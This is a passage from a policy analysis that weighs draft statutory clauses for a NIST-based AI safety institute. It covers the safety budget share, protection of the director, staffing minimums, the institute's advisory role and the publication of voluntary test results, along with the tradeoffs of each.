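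| Mission | "The Institute shall spend at least one-third of its funds evaluating risks to public safety, including loss of human control over AI." | Money could be stuck there when another danger is more urgent |
| Director | "The Secretary shall give Congress written reasons 30 days before removing the Director. A career deputy shall fill any vacancy." | A poor director would stay longer, and the secretary could not choose the stand-in |
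| Publication | "The Director shall publish each testing agreement within 30 days and the results of each evaluation within 90 days, omitting classified information and trade secrets." | Companies might refuse voluntary tests |
| Capacity | "The Institute shall have at least 40 technical employees. The Secretary may not impair its ability to perform its duties or move its supervision outside NIST." | The number could soon be wrong, and a useful move would need a new law |
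| Role in government | "No agency shall set rules for testing AI models before release without the Institute's written advice." | Urgent decisions could take longer |

The mission clause would have limited Lutnick's change of emphasis most directly. He could still have added work on Chinese models, but he would have had to leave a third of the budget for safety. However, a secretary could get around the clause by labeling a cybersecurity test as work on public safety. Narrower wording would prevent that but become outdated sooner. If Congress had listed the main AI risks in 2023, it might well have given cyberattacks less weight than the models of 2026 warranted.

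Congress could try to go further and forbid removing the director without good cause. The director of a small center inside NIST is probably an inferior officer, and *Trump v. Slaughter* left the law on removing such officers uncertain. A requirement to give notice and reasons is more likely to hold up in court. It would not have saved Burns if the White House was determined to replace him, but the administration would have had to explain his removal in writing.

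The ban on impairing the institute's work borrows from the 2006 law on FEMA, which Judge Illston relied on in September 2026. Its drawback is that the institute might be better off elsewhere, and a strict clause would require Congress to pass another law before any move, even one that everyone wanted. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to another department, such as Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The June bill lets the secretary study a transfer within Commerce.

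A court can check a minimum staffing level more easily than a duty to "evaluate", but a secretary may then hire only the minimum. The June bill says the secretary "shall appoint not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the general power to hire staff. The committee treated the limit as a cap on specially paid experts, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant, but a secretary who wanted to keep the center small could try to apply it to all staff. Obernolte offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the cap.

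The clause on the institute's role in government would have been the hardest for the White House to accept, because the NSA can run classified tests that NIST cannot, and a dangerous model might need a decision within days. A deadline would limit the delay. If the institute had ten days to advise and the agency could then proceed without it, Trump could still have put the NSA in charge in June 2026, but the center would have had a formal say first.

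A publication requirement would be the most useful single clause. It would have prevented the June 2026 halt, except for material that had to stay secret, and outsiders could have used the reports to see whether the center was still testing American models. It would also be easier to enforce than the other clauses. Congress could let anyone who requests an overdue report sue for it, as people already do under the Freedom of Information Act, without having to prove they lost a grant or job.

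Because all the tests are voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing report can decline to take part, leaving the center with nothing to publish. Congress could soften the clause by letting the director wait to publish until a model is on sale, or hold back a report for six months after telling the committees why. Each exception would keep more companies in the program but also give a secretary another lawful reason for delay.
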